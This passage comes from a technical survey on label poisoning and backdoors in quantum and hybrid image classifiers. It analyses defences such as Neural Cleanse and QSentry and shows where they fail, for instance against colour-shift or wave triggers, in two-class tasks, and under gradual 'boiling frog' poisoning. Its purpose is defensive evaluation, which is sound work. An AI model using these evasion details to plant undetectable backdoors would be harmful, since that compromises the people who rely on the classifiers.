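Epa, Epa and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits*. They froze a pretrained image network, condensed its output to eight numbers, and passed these to either an eight-qubit circuit or a small classical layer with the same number of parameters. The two versions did equally well on clean labels. With half the labels wrong at random, the hybrid model with the circuit scored 89.75% on tissue images and the classical version scored 78.96%. This gap of about 11 points is much smaller than the gap of about 40 points in the survey's digit experiment. Epa and colleagues also found that the circuit could learn the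 wrong labels. Its advantage was that it stayed more stable during long training, and they leave open whether an equally smooth classical layer would do as well.

### The case for quantum resilience

Chen and Zhang trained a ten-qubit circuit and a classical network on 500 images of the digits 1 and 9, flipped a growing share of the training labels, and measured accuracy on 1,000 clean images. The classical network got steadily worse. The quantum circuit stayed accurate until about half the labels were wrong, and then its accuracy collapsed, which they compare to a phase transition.

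By the majority argument, though, any two-class model that cannot memorise should collapse when 50% of the labels are flipped. Flipping 60% of the labels is equivalent to flipping 40% and swapping the names of the classes. Chen and Zhang also tried smaller classical networks, down to hidden layers of eight and two units, and these still declined steadily. But they tested these networks on the physics task, where each input has 8,192 numbers, so even the smallest had over 65,000 weights for about 200 examples. The circuits had a few hundred angles at most. The test therefore does not show whether the circuits were resilient because they are quantum or because they had too little capacity to memorise.

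They also studied unlearning, the removal of bad examples' influence after training. When models had been trained with 30% wrong labels, the quantum ones often recovered faster through corrective training than through retraining from scratch, while the classical network did best with retraining from scratch. They assumed a complete list of the bad examples, but a defender would first have to find those examples.

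Sultanow, Selimllari and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Error Propagation*, trained a quantum support vector machine to tell cylinders from cones in synthetic radar data. This classifier draws the widest possible boundary between two classes and uses a quantum circuit to measure how similar two inputs are. The quantum version scored 100% whether or not the labels were poisoned in the manner of QUID, and the classical version went from 50% to 49%. Since guessing gives 50%, the classical model had learned nothing even without poisoning, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of poisoning. All the accuracies had a standard deviation of zero over 30 runs, which suggests that the task was very easy for the quantum model or that the runs barely differed. The paper's proof starts from small errors in a qubit's rotation angles, whereas the experiment changed labels.

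These findings only partly conflict with QUID. With two classes there is only one wrong label to choose, so QUID just flips the labels of most of the selected examples, and a model may well stay accurate at poisoning rates below 50%. QUID's advantage over random flipping appears with more classes, where it can assign wrong labels consistently. The results still conflict at low rates, since 10% poisoning was nearly harmless on Kundu and Ghosh's digits but very damaging in the rerun.

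### A tolerant model gives less warning

If a model keeps its accuracy with 30% of its training labels wrong, a defender cannot detect the wrong labels from its accuracy. The immediate damage is small, but the defender also fails to learn that the data supplier is careless or hostile, and the same supplier may have planted a trigger.

In an example from network security, Ajmal and colleagues relabelled some of the attacks in their training data as harmless traffic. With 10% of the attack labels changed, the selected model caught every attack in the test set and raised false alarms on 5.1% of harmless traffic. That works out at an accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 92.2% for the selected clean model, so a buyer would have preferred the poisoned one. With 15% changed, the selected model missed 38.7% of attacks. All five training runs at that rate ended near 76% accuracy, but this is not a clear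 sign of poisoning because some of the clean runs ended near 75%.

Models that retrain regularly on new data can be poisoned gradually. *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* (Wiebe and Kumar, 2017) describes the "boiling frog" attack, in which the amount of bad data rises slowly, so each new model differs little from the last. Comparing every version with the original on a single old test set would make the accumulated loss of accuracy easier to see.

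### When the validation labels are wrong too

Many developers split one dataset into a training part and a validation part. If someone tampered with the labels before the split, both parts contain wrong labels. Let $A$ be the true accuracy in a two-class task and $\eta$ the share of wrong validation labels, scattered at random. The measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\eta)A + \eta(1-A).$$

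A prediction on a mislabelled example counts as correct only when it is actually wrong. If the true accuracy is 95% and 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. This is an unremarkable score for a small quantum classifier, and a developer might blame the circuit for it.

Wrong labels that follow a pattern are worse, because a model can learn them. Suppose a second model has learned to give the wrong answer on exactly the kind of example the attacker mislabelled, but otherwise follows the labels as well as the sound model does. It agrees with 95% of the validation labels, but its true accuracy is 86%. It would score nine points above the sound model on the validation set, although its true accuracy is nine points lower. Ajmal and colleagues' experiment carries this risk because they changed labels before setting aside the validation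 data, so they could not use clean labels to choose among the training runs.

### Losses confined to one class

Even with perfect validation labels, a targeted attack can be hard to detect from accuracy averaged over all classes. Suppose a model recognises each of ten equally common digits 92% of the time, and poisoning lowers its accuracy on the 4s to 82%. Overall accuracy falls only from 92% to 91%, and training from a different random starting point could easily change it by as much.

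Per-class accuracy shows the full ten-point loss, but detecting it requires enough test images. With 100 images per digit, the standard error of the difference in accuracy on the 4s between a clean and a poisoned model is about 4.7 points, so a ten-point loss is only just noticeable. A defender who checks all ten digits also has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing a drop of at least two standard errors on some digit by luck. With 1,000 images per digit, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the loss is clear. Several clean reference models would also help, since training runs may differ more in accuracy on single classes than overall.

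A confusion matrix also shows the direction of the errors, because it counts how often the model mistakes each class for each other class. If nearly all the misclassified 4s are classified as 9s, that fits a targeted attack, though models trained on clean data also confuse these digits. An attack like QUID should produce more unusual mistakes, because it picks the least similar class. In Ajmal and colleagues' experiment, false alarms fell from 11.1% to 2.8% as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 15%, while missed attacks rose from 0% to 38.7%. This shift from false alarms to missed attacks is more informative than an accuracy of 76%. A confusion matrix doesn't help if the validation labels carry the same changes, since a 4 classified as a 9 then counts as correct.

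### Training curves and a second source of labels

Random label flipping can show up in the training results of exactly those models that tolerate it. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, the quantum model's accuracy on its own training data fell as they flipped more labels, while its accuracy on clean validation images held up. If 20% of the training labels are wrong but a two-class model still predicts the true class 98% of the time, it would score 98% on clean images and about 79% on its training set. Models usually score slightly higher on their training data than on new data, so a gap this large in the opposite direction suggests wrong labels. Training loss would also level off well above zero.

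A circuit too weak for the task also has a high training loss, but it should do badly on clean validation images. The sign of poisoning, a high training loss alongside good validation results, disappears if the model memorises the wrong labels, as Epa and colleagues' circuit could, or if the validation set contains the same share of wrong labels. It would not reveal a working backdoor either, because a model that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned examples well.

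The best remedy is a validation set from another source, labeled by people who had no access to the training data. In the example with 10% wrong labels, the model would score 86% on the supplied validation set and 95% on the independent one, and just 200 independent images would be enough to measure the 95% to within about 1.5 points. A clearly higher score on the independent set has fewer explanations other than wrong labels than a lower score does. The cyberattack detector lost 15 points on a separate test set because the new data were different, and as far as anyone knows, its labels were correct.

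If people can judge the examples by eye, they can also relabel a random sample of the supplied validation set. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one mislabeled example more than 99% of the time. Relabeling digits is easy, but network traffic records need an expert or a second measurement. Finding the individual bad examples in a whole training set is harder.

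## Can a defender find the trigger by searching for it?

Someone who buys a finished classifier has no training set to relabel, but with the model and some clean images they can search for a pattern that makes the model assign images of every kind to a single class. If the model has a working fixed trigger, at least one such pattern must exist. Clean models have such patterns too, because covering enough of any image with a picture of a 6 makes the model classify it as a 6. The defender therefore has to judge whether the pattern is suspiciously small.

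### How Neural Cleanse works

Wang, Yao and colleagues, who are not the team behind QSentry, published the best-known search of this kind in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), for ordinary neural networks. Two arrays describe a possible trigger. The pattern $\Delta$ holds new pixel values, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

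$$x'_i = (1-m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\Delta_i.$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 overwrites it. The defender picks a class $t$ and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the usual classification loss, which is low when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to $t$. The second is the size of the mask, with a weight $\lambda$. An optimiser changes the mask and pattern in small steps along the gradient, which gives the direction in which the total falls fastest. Along the way it adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to $t$. The defender then repeats the search for every other class.

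If a 16-pixel patch makes the model classify every image as a 6, the search for class 6 should need a mask of no more than about 16 pixels. The other classes have no such shortcut, so the mask has to cover enough of the image to make a 3 or a 7 look like, say, a 4.

In a test on digit images, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, and the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same place. For two face-recognition models with a different type of backdoor, the recovered masks were in other parts of the image and 6 to 11 times smaller than the attacker's trigger. The recovered patterns still worked at least 97.5% of the time, so a defender can find a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger.

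### The anomaly index

The search gives one mask size $s_k$ for each class $k$. Neural Cleanse compares them with

$$\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances $|s_k - \text{median}|$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

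For example, if a model has four classes with mask sizes of 20, 95, 100 and 105, the median size is 97.5. The distances from that median are 77.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the median distance is 5.

| Mask size | Distance from the median | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5 | 10.5 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 105 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The first class stands out clearly only because the other three have masks of similar size. If those masks had sizes of 60, 100 and 140, the mask of size 20 would have an index of 1.0 and the defender would not flag it.

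Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six infected models with between 10 and 2,622 classes. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The method also flagged 23 clean classes in an infected model with 1,283 classes.

With few classes, false alarms could be common. Suppose a clean model has four classes whose mask sizes vary independently and follow the same normal distribution. The smallest mask would have an index above 2 in about 21% of such models, or about 23% with three classes. Sizes with a long tail towards large masks would cause fewer false alarms. It is therefore misleading to treat the index as the probability of a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) does this when it calls any model with an index above 2 more than 95% likely to have one. If one four-class model in a hundred had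 a backdoor and the method caught every one, only about one in twenty flagged models would have one.

### Two classes always give 0.67

Many quantum experiments use only two classes, and there the index doesn't work at all. Let the two mask sizes be $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$. The median is halfway between them, so both are at a distance of $(b-a)/2$ from it. The median of two equal distances is that same distance, which gives

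$$\text{index} = \frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826 \times (b-a)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

for both classes. Masks of size 5 and 200 produce the same index as masks of size 99 and 100, and neither pair can ever reach 2. (If the sizes are equal, the index is 0 divided by 0.) A study that ran Neural Cleanse on a classifier for the digits 1 and 7 and reported an index below 2 would have shown nothing about the backdoor.

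The search still works with two classes and returns two masks, but the defender has no standard for how small a mask should be in a clean model.

A defender who has trusted data and knows the circuit design can train clean reference models for comparison. Suppose the defender trains 19 and runs the same search on each. If the suspect model is also clean and was trained comparably, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the smallest mask of all 20 models for a given class. If the defender flags a suspect whose mask is smallest for either of the two classes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 10. Training 19 reference models would be expensive if they need quantum hardware.

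*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a test that needs no reference models. The defender takes, for example, 20 images of a 1 and finds the smallest change to each that makes the model classify it as a 7. The defender then tries each change on the other 19 images, measures the share that also switch class, and averages these shares over all 20 changes. In a clean model, a change found for one image should usually fail on the others. In a model with a backdoor, the search tends to find something like the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. The test flags the class if the average is above one half.

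The threshold has a simple basis. For two random images from the same class, let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change also works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. The average is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}),$$

so it exceeds one half exactly when mutual success is more likely than mutual failure. Xiang and colleagues report that the test worked on six image collections with classical networks.

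This test may work less well on quantum classifiers. In a model with a single straight boundary between two classes, the smallest change that flips an image's class moves it directly towards the boundary. The change for an image far from the boundary also works on a nearer one, but not the other way round, so in practically every pair of images, exactly one image's change works on the other. The average is therefore one half even without a backdoor. Deep networks have more complicated boundaries, so clean ones stay further below the threshold. A small circuit with amplitude encoding, whose measured outputs are only quadratic in the pixel values, might come much closer to it, but nobody seems to have checked.

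A defender can also train a detector on many models. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, feed a fixed set of patterns to a network and judge from its outputs whether it has a backdoor. As Xiang and colleagues point out, this requires a collection of clean models for the same task. Training many small quantum classifiers would take little computation, but the detector may recognise only backdoors similar to those in its training data.

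### The five-minute detection

*QDoor*, a 2023 paper, appears to contain the earliest test on a quantum classifier. It reports that an existing detector, cited as Neural Cleanse, found a conventional backdoor and its one-qubit trigger in an uncompiled eight-qubit circuit within five minutes.

The running time is the only measurement the paper reports. It doesn't give the anomaly index, the mask sizes, the number of models tested or the number of classes, and it doesn't mention testing a clean model to check for false alarms. The example circuit just before this test distinguishes two kinds of clothing. If the detection was on that circuit, the index was 0.67 and the researchers must have recognised the trigger some other way, perhaps because they already knew which qubit it was on. The paper also has circuits for four classes, where the index could have worked.

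A trigger on one of eight input values is also about the easiest target there is. If an angle-encoding circuit uses each value once, any measured output depends on a single value $x_i$ as

$$f(x_i) = a + b\cos x_i + c\sin x_i$$

while the other seven values stay fixed. Three measurements determine $a$, $b$ and $c$, and therefore the output for every possible value of $x_i$. One circuit for the original image and two more for each of the eight inputs make 17 circuits per image. For 100 images at 1,024 shots each, this comes to about 1.7 million runs, or three minutes at an assumed 10,000 runs per second. From those curves a defender can find every one-qubit trigger that works on most of the images, without any optimisation. The same approach would not be feasible for arbitrary patterns across 256 pixels.

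*QDoor* argues that detectors find conventional backdoors easily because quantum classifiers have few classes and fewer than a hundred qubits. Having few classes makes the search faster but the anomaly index less reliable. The paper does not report running the detector on its own attack, which creates a backdoor that appears only after compilation. It suggests searching the compiled circuit instead, but does not test this.

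### A colour shift in a hybrid model

*Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024), by Guo, Jiang and colleagues, reports the other quantum test of Neural Cleanse. Their models pass a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels through ResNet, a standard image network, and then through a ten-qubit circuit with six layers. The trigger slightly shifts the colours of the whole image by multiplying its red, green and blue values by three fixed factors. On photographs from ten classes, the attack success rate was above 99%. The anomaly index stayed below 2 for clean and backdoored models, and the recovered triggers looked like noise.

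Guo and colleagues explain that the colour shift changes each image differently, so there is no fixed pattern to reconstruct. The change to each pixel does depend on its original colour, but the mask and pattern could still imitate the shift fairly well by blending a faint tint into the whole image. How Neural Cleanse measures trigger size probably matters just as much. The image has 50,176 pixels, so a mask value of only 0.05 at every pixel adds up to about 2,500, the same as an opaque patch of 50 by 50 pixels. A tint that people would hardly notice therefore measures as a large trigger.

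The experiment also lacks a control. The same study planted patch backdoors that worked up to 98% of the time in these hybrid models, but it does not report running Neural Cleanse on those backdoors. If the search had found them and missed the colour shift, the colour shift would clearly be the reason it failed. But the search may have been unable to find any backdoor in these models, perhaps because of its settings.

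The result is also limited evidence about quantum circuits. When the researchers froze the clean ResNet and trained only the rest of the model on poisoned images, the attack success rate was 0%. This suggests that the backdoor depends on the classical layers and that freezing them is an effective defense, although ordinary classification errors alone should have produced a rate slightly above 0%.

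There seems to be no later trigger search designed for quantum models. Zhang and colleagues test other defences in their two 2026 attack papers, but not trigger search. The Q-DIBA paper does say that Neural Cleanse would miss its image-specific triggers because the method looks for a single shared one. Wang and colleagues discuss Neural Cleanse in the QSentry paper but leave it out of their comparison. Neural Cleanse is still used on classical models, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), a paper on image encoders that runs it with 300 optimisation steps per class.

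### What gradients cost on quantum hardware

Neural Cleanse needs to know how the output changes when each pixel changes. In a classical network, one backward pass through the layers gives all these gradients together, at a cost similar to a few ordinary predictions. On a quantum machine this is impossible because measuring the intermediate states would destroy them. The defender has to run the circuit again with slightly different settings. For a standard rotation by an angle $\theta$, the parameter-shift rule gives the exact gradient from two further settings:

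$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = \frac{f(\theta + \pi/2) - f(\theta - \pi/2)}{2}.$$

An eight-qubit circuit with angle encoding has eight input angles, so each image requires 16 circuits at every step. With 100 images, 300 steps, four classes and 1,024 shots per circuit, the search takes about 2 billion runs. At 10,000 runs per second that is 55 hours.

With amplitude encoding, the number of circuits per image rises from 16 to 510, because preparing 256 amplitudes by a standard method takes 255 rotations, each of which depends on many pixels. The same search would then take more than 70 days, or about a week if each step used ten random images instead of 100.

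A hybrid model requires fewer circuits than its image size suggests, because the defender needs shifted circuits only for the angles that enter the quantum part. With ten qubits, that means 20 shifted circuits per image if each angle occurs once. Ordinary backpropagation, the backward pass described above, then carries the gradients through the classical layers to the pixels.

None of this matters to someone who has the parameters of a small model, because a simulator can calculate the gradients directly. With amplitude encoding there is an even simpler way. Each measured output has the form

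$$f(x) = \frac{x^{\mathsf T} M x}{x^{\mathsf T} x},$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix of 256 by 256 numbers that depends only on the circuit. After calculating $M$ once for each measured qubit, the defender can run the whole search without simulating the circuit again. The high costs apply to models too large to simulate and to customers who can only send queries. With angle encoding, such a customer can still estimate gradients by submitting shifted inputs, provided the service accepts them and returns the measured averages. If it returns only the predicted class, the parameter-shift rule is no use.

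### Noisy and vanishing gradients

Shot noise makes a gradient-based search for the trigger slower but not impossible. Wang and colleagues argue in the QSentry paper that measurement noise hides the regularities such a search needs, but they did not test this. With $N$ shots per setting, the standard error of a parameter-shift gradient is at most $1/\sqrt{2N}$, or 0.022 for 1,024 shots. At that error, the estimate of a true gradient of 0.01 has the wrong sign about a third of the time. Averaging over 100 images reduces the error to about 0.002, which is small enough for the search to make progress. Anyone who trains a quantum classifier on hardware has to work with gradients just as noisy.

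Very small gradients are a more serious problem. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe the barren plateau, in which gradients shrink exponentially as circuits get deeper or gain qubits. In a circuit with fully random settings, a typical gradient roughly halves with every two additional qubits, reaching about 0.06 at eight qubits and 0.001 at twenty. To measure a gradient of 0.001 with a margin of two standard errors, a defender would need 2 million shots per setting.

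That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a trained model. A classifier that distinguishes digits well must give clearly different outputs for a 3 and a 6, so its output must change noticeably somewhere between the two images. But gradients could still be tiny at the search's starting point, or in the direction of the trigger. Running the search from several random starting points would help, but would take proportionally more computation.

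### Which version of the image to search

A defender can search for the trigger among full images or among the reduced inputs that the circuit receives. Searching the reduced inputs means optimising far fewer numbers, and it avoids the problem of calculating gradients through the reduction. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the brightest pixel in each block, so the other pixels have a gradient of zero.

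However, the search may find inputs that no real image could produce. *QDoor* partly uses principal component analysis, which turns each image into a few weighted sums of its pixels. Changing one sum while keeping the others fixed may require pixels brighter than white or darker than black. A defender should therefore try to turn a recovered pattern back into a valid image and test it through the complete model. A defender who queries a hosted model may not know how it reduces images, and would then have to search among full images.

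The two stages also give different mask sizes, which aren't comparable because one pixel in a 16 by 16 image corresponds to about three in the original.

### Triggers that are not small

Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker wants to cover as little of the image as possible. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes how this assumption fails for triggers that imitate natural reflections. These triggers barely change how the image looks, but they cover so much of it that their masks are large. The backdoor can then go unnoticed even if the search reconstructs the trigger correctly, because the index only flags small masks.

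The smooth wave in HarmQ is a similar case. Reproducing only its bright half on a dark background takes a mask of size 41 in an image of 256 pixels, compared with 3 for a patch of three bright pixels. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the other half subtracts brightness even from pixels that are already black. A search limited to valid pixel values would exclude the resulting negative values.

Measuring size differently may not help much. Total squared change is a natural measure for amplitude encoding, but by that measure the wave is stronger than the digit itself. Even in a clean model, a pattern that strong could probably push most images into a chosen class if it looked like a typical example of that class. The wave may not be unusually small for a change that moves images into the target class, in which case no comparison of sizes would reveal it.

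Later searches for classical networks allow other kinds of trigger. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that existing methods look for fixed patterns and miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Much of the same team then designed a more general method, *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), for several kinds of trigger at once. It would be an obvious candidate for finding the colour shift and the wave, but there seems to be no published test of it on a quantum classifier. Allowing more kinds of trigger also gives the search more ways to find a pattern that works on a clean model.

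### Patterns that work on clean models

A search can recover a pattern that sends almost every image to one class even when that class is clean, so finding such a pattern doesn't prove there is a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* shows an example for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that resembled an airplane and made the model classify other images as airplanes almost every time. Nobody had poisoned the airplane class, and the search had instead found the features the model normally uses to recognise airplanes.

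A defender can settle such a case by looking at the pattern. A pattern that looks like an airplane is a reasonable cause for the answer "airplane", but a white square in the corner is not. This is harder with quantum classifiers, because a pattern of 16 by 16 pixels shows little detail and a pattern of eight numbers may not resemble anything recognizable.

The settings of the search also affect the result. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that Neural Cleanse was unstable on classical networks and needed careful tuning to the dataset, the model and even the shape of the trigger. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't tune the search to it. There are also no established settings for quantum classifiers.

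A defender who can train reference models can at least measure how well the search works on the suspect model's circuit. Running the search with the same settings on clean reference models gives its false alarm rate. The defender can also plant a simple backdoor in a few more reference models, confirm that the backdoor works, and check whether the search finds it. If the search misses it, a negative result on the suspect model is very weak evidence that the model is clean.

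## Do the measured outputs give triggered inputs away?

Even if a search for the trigger misses a backdoor, the model's operator may notice it in the measured outputs once an attacker sends triggered inputs. QSentry, a method for quantum classifiers, looks through a batch of inputs for a small group with unusual outputs. STRIP, an older method for classical networks, alters each input and checks whether the prediction is suspiciously hard to change.

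### How QSentry works

Wang and colleagues published QSentry in November 2025. The defender runs a batch of inputs through the classifier and records one expectation value per qubit for each input $x_i$:

$$m_i = (\langle Z_1\rangle_i, \dots, \langle Z_Q\rangle_i).$$

With eight qubits and 1,000 inputs, this gives a table of 1,000 rows and eight columns. (The circuit in the experiments bases its prediction on only two of these values, and it isn't clear whether the clustering used two or all eight.)

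The next step uses independent component analysis to reduce the number of columns. This method looks for weighted sums of the columns whose values are as far as possible from a normal distribution. A small group of inputs far from the rest makes a distribution clearly non-normal, so this step can help expose such a group.

K-means clustering then divides the rows into $K$ groups by placing $K$ centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each row to its nearest centre. QSentry treats the smallest group as suspect. The reasoning is that the model may label both a triggered 1 and a real 7 as "7", but the triggered image still has the features of a 1, so the model's outputs for the two should differ.

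The paper is inconsistent about the number of clusters, $K$. The algorithm estimates it from the data, one formula sets it to three, and another includes only a clean cluster and a backdoor cluster. The results show three clusters, one each for the 1s, the 7s and the triggered inputs. With only two clusters, the smaller one would have contained practically all the 1s or all the 7s.

K-means has no preference for small, distant groups. Suppose 500 real 7s follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in their widest direction. Splitting them down the middle lowers the sum of squares by about

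$$500 \times \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2 \approx 318\,\sigma^2.$$

QSentry needs a much wider gap between triggered and clean inputs when triggers are rare. Giving five triggered inputs at distance $D$ their own centre lowers the sum of squared distances to the centres by about $5D^2$. That is the better use of a third centre only if $D$ is more than about $8\sigma$. With 50 triggered inputs, $2.5\sigma$ is enough.

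### The silhouette coefficient

Wang and colleagues use the silhouette coefficient to judge how well the clusters separate. For an input $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

If the distances are 0.1 and 0.4, the coefficient is 0.75. A value near 1 means the input is well inside its cluster, a value near 0 means it is on the border, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster.

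At the lowest poisoning rate, the triggered inputs had coefficients of 0.36 to 0.45, while those of the clean inputs were consistently high. A low coefficient means that a cluster is poorly separated, so these values only weakly support the idea that triggered inputs form their own group, although Wang and colleagues take them as confirmation that the backdoor distorts the outputs.

Values like these can occur without any gap. If points lie evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line in half, their average coefficient is 0.63, though it is usually lower in more dimensions. The average over a whole batch is no better as a warning sign, because five inputs in 1,000 hardly affect it. The method compares the coefficient with a preset threshold, but the paper doesn't give the threshold's value.

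### Three poisoning rates and four attacks

The experiments used a simulated circuit with eight qubits and eight layers, trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. The attacker wanted the circuit to classify triggered 1s as 7s. Three attacks poisoned the training data, using a patch, a faint overlay of an image from the target class, or a smooth wave. The fourth inserted gates into the circuit, following QTrojan.

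Each batch held 500 real 7s and 500 images of a 1, some of which had a trigger. The poisoning rate is a share of the 1s, so a rate of 1% means five triggered inputs, or 0.5% of the batch. The table gives the size of the flagged cluster and the F1 score.

| Attack | 1% (5 triggered) | 5% (25 triggered) | 10% (50 triggered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7 flagged, 83.3% | 30 flagged, 90.9% | 53 flagged, 97.1% |
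| Overlay | 8 flagged, 76.9% | 31 flagged, 89.3% | 53 flagged, 97.1% |
| Wave | 9 flagged, 71.4% | 36 flagged, 82.0% | 61 flagged, 90.1% |
| Inserted gates | 9 flagged, 71.4% | 37 flagged, 80.6% | 63 flagged, 88.5% |
| Mean F1 | 75.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% |

The F1 score combines missed triggers and false alarms in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{flagged} + \text{triggered}}.$$

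Here $TP$ is the number of triggered inputs that the method flags, $FP$ the number of clean inputs it flags, and $FN$ the number of triggered inputs it misses. With patches at 1%, the method flagged seven inputs, and five inputs in total had a trigger. An F1 score of 83.3% then means $2\,TP = 0.833 \times (7 + 5) = 10$, so the method flagged all five triggered inputs.

The same calculation works for every cell. Across the twelve batches, QSentry flagged all 320 triggered inputs and 77 clean ones, 63 of which were real 7s. This makes sense because a working trigger moves an image's outputs towards those of the 7s.

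The perfect detection rate is surprising because the attacks succeeded less often at 1% poisoning than at 10%. If a trigger fails and the model still classifies the image as a 1, the model's outputs for it should resemble those for other 1s, and QSentry should miss it. Perhaps the attacks happened to succeed on every triggered image in these batches, or perhaps triggered images produce unusual outputs even when the attack fails.

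Five inputs is also a very small sample. A detector that catches only 55% of triggered inputs would catch all five about one time in twenty.

### Why accuracy says little about rare triggers

At the 1% rate, a detector that never flags anything would miss every trigger but still classify 995 of the 1,000 inputs correctly. Its accuracy of 99.5% would equal QSentry's reported accuracy on the wave. F1 is the better measure here because this detector would score 0.

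F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common triggers are. From the 1% rate to the 10% rate, the detection rate stayed at 100% and the mean number of false alarms per batch rose from 3.25 to 7.5. The detector got slightly worse by those two measures, but its mean F1 score rose from 75.8% to 93.2% because there were more triggered inputs to find.

Triggers might be far rarer in practice. Suppose one input in 10,000 has a trigger, and a detector catches every one but also flags 0.2% of clean inputs, the false alarm rate in the patch example. Out of a million inputs, it would flag the 100 triggered ones and about 2,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in twenty flagged inputs would have a trigger, and the F1 score would be about 9%.

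A person can still check the flagged inputs if they are images. Looking at seven images of digits takes a few seconds, and it is easy to see when the model has classified a 1 as a 7. Sorting through 2,000 flagged records of network traffic would be much more work.

### A clean batch also has a smallest cluster

QSentry can find triggered inputs only if the batch contains some. A buyer who runs it on a clean validation set won't detect a backdoor, even one that works every time. It is therefore useful for checking suspect inputs or monitoring a model in operation, but not as an acceptance test on clean data.

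K-means also returns a smallest cluster when a batch is clean. That cluster might consist of badly written digits, or of 7s with a bar through the stem. In the example with one triggered input in 10,000, about 90% of batches of 1,000 would contain no trigger, but k-means would still return a smallest cluster for each.

Wang and colleagues require the separation measures to pass preset thresholds before QSentry raises an alarm. But they don't give those thresholds, and none of their tables has a row for a clean model or for a batch without triggers. The share of clean batches that would cause an alarm is therefore unknown. The false alarms in the table include only clean inputs that ended up in the same cluster as triggered ones.

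The equal numbers of 1s and 7s made the task easier too. If one class is rare, it may form the smallest cluster. When 1% of network traffic is malicious, for example, QSentry might flag the attacks that the classifier is supposed to recognise.

A defender with trusted inputs could run the procedure on many clean batches and set the thresholds from the results. It may be simpler to drop the clustering, record the outputs of trusted inputs in each class, and measure how far each new input's outputs lie from the trusted outputs for the class the model predicts. This method needs no triggered examples and could flag a single triggered input, which k-means would rarely put in a cluster of its own.

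### Is QSentry better than other detectors?

Wang and colleagues compared QSentry with three existing methods. MSPC checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is scaled. Distill to Detect trains a second model to imitate the suspect one, in a way that amplifies the backdoor's effects. Q-Detection uses a combination of quantum and classical computing to screen data for poisoned examples. They also tried clustering the pixels directly, without the quantum classifier. These are the mean F1 scores over the four attacks:

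| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the pixels | 62.6% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Distill to Detect | 71.1% | 79.9% | 88.0% |
| MSPC | 71.9% | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| Q-Detection | 73.7% | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| QSentry | 75.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% |

QSentry scores highest for every attack and every rate, but its lead over Q-Detection is only about two points. With patches at the 1% rate, the scores are 83.3% and 81.2%. A false alarm on one more image would have lowered QSentry's score to 76.9%, below Q-Detection's. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three to five runs but don't report how much the runs differed.

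Some of the competitors' figures also contradict each other. MSPC has an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 77.1% on patches at the 1% rate. In a batch of 1,000, that accuracy means eight errors, and with five triggered inputs the highest possible F1 score would then be $10/18$, or 55.6%. None of the twelve scores for the three competitors at this rate is possible in a batch like the one QSentry had. Averaging over runs could explain the figures only if the runs differed greatly. The competitors may have been tested on different data, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of which method is best.

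It is unclear which method the MSPC rows describe, because the paper cites a different method, IBD-PSC, as the source for MSPC. Scaling is also a strange test for this classifier because amplitude encoding discards overall brightness. Multiplying all the pixels by a constant leaves the quantum state unchanged, unless the program clips pixels that exceed the maximum brightness. Without clipping, clean and triggered images would both keep their predictions, so the test would have little basis for telling them apart. The comparison doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

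### The cost in shots

On a quantum computer, the defender has to estimate the outputs from repeated runs. If a qubit's true average is $m$, the standard error after $S$ shots is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-m^2}{S}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

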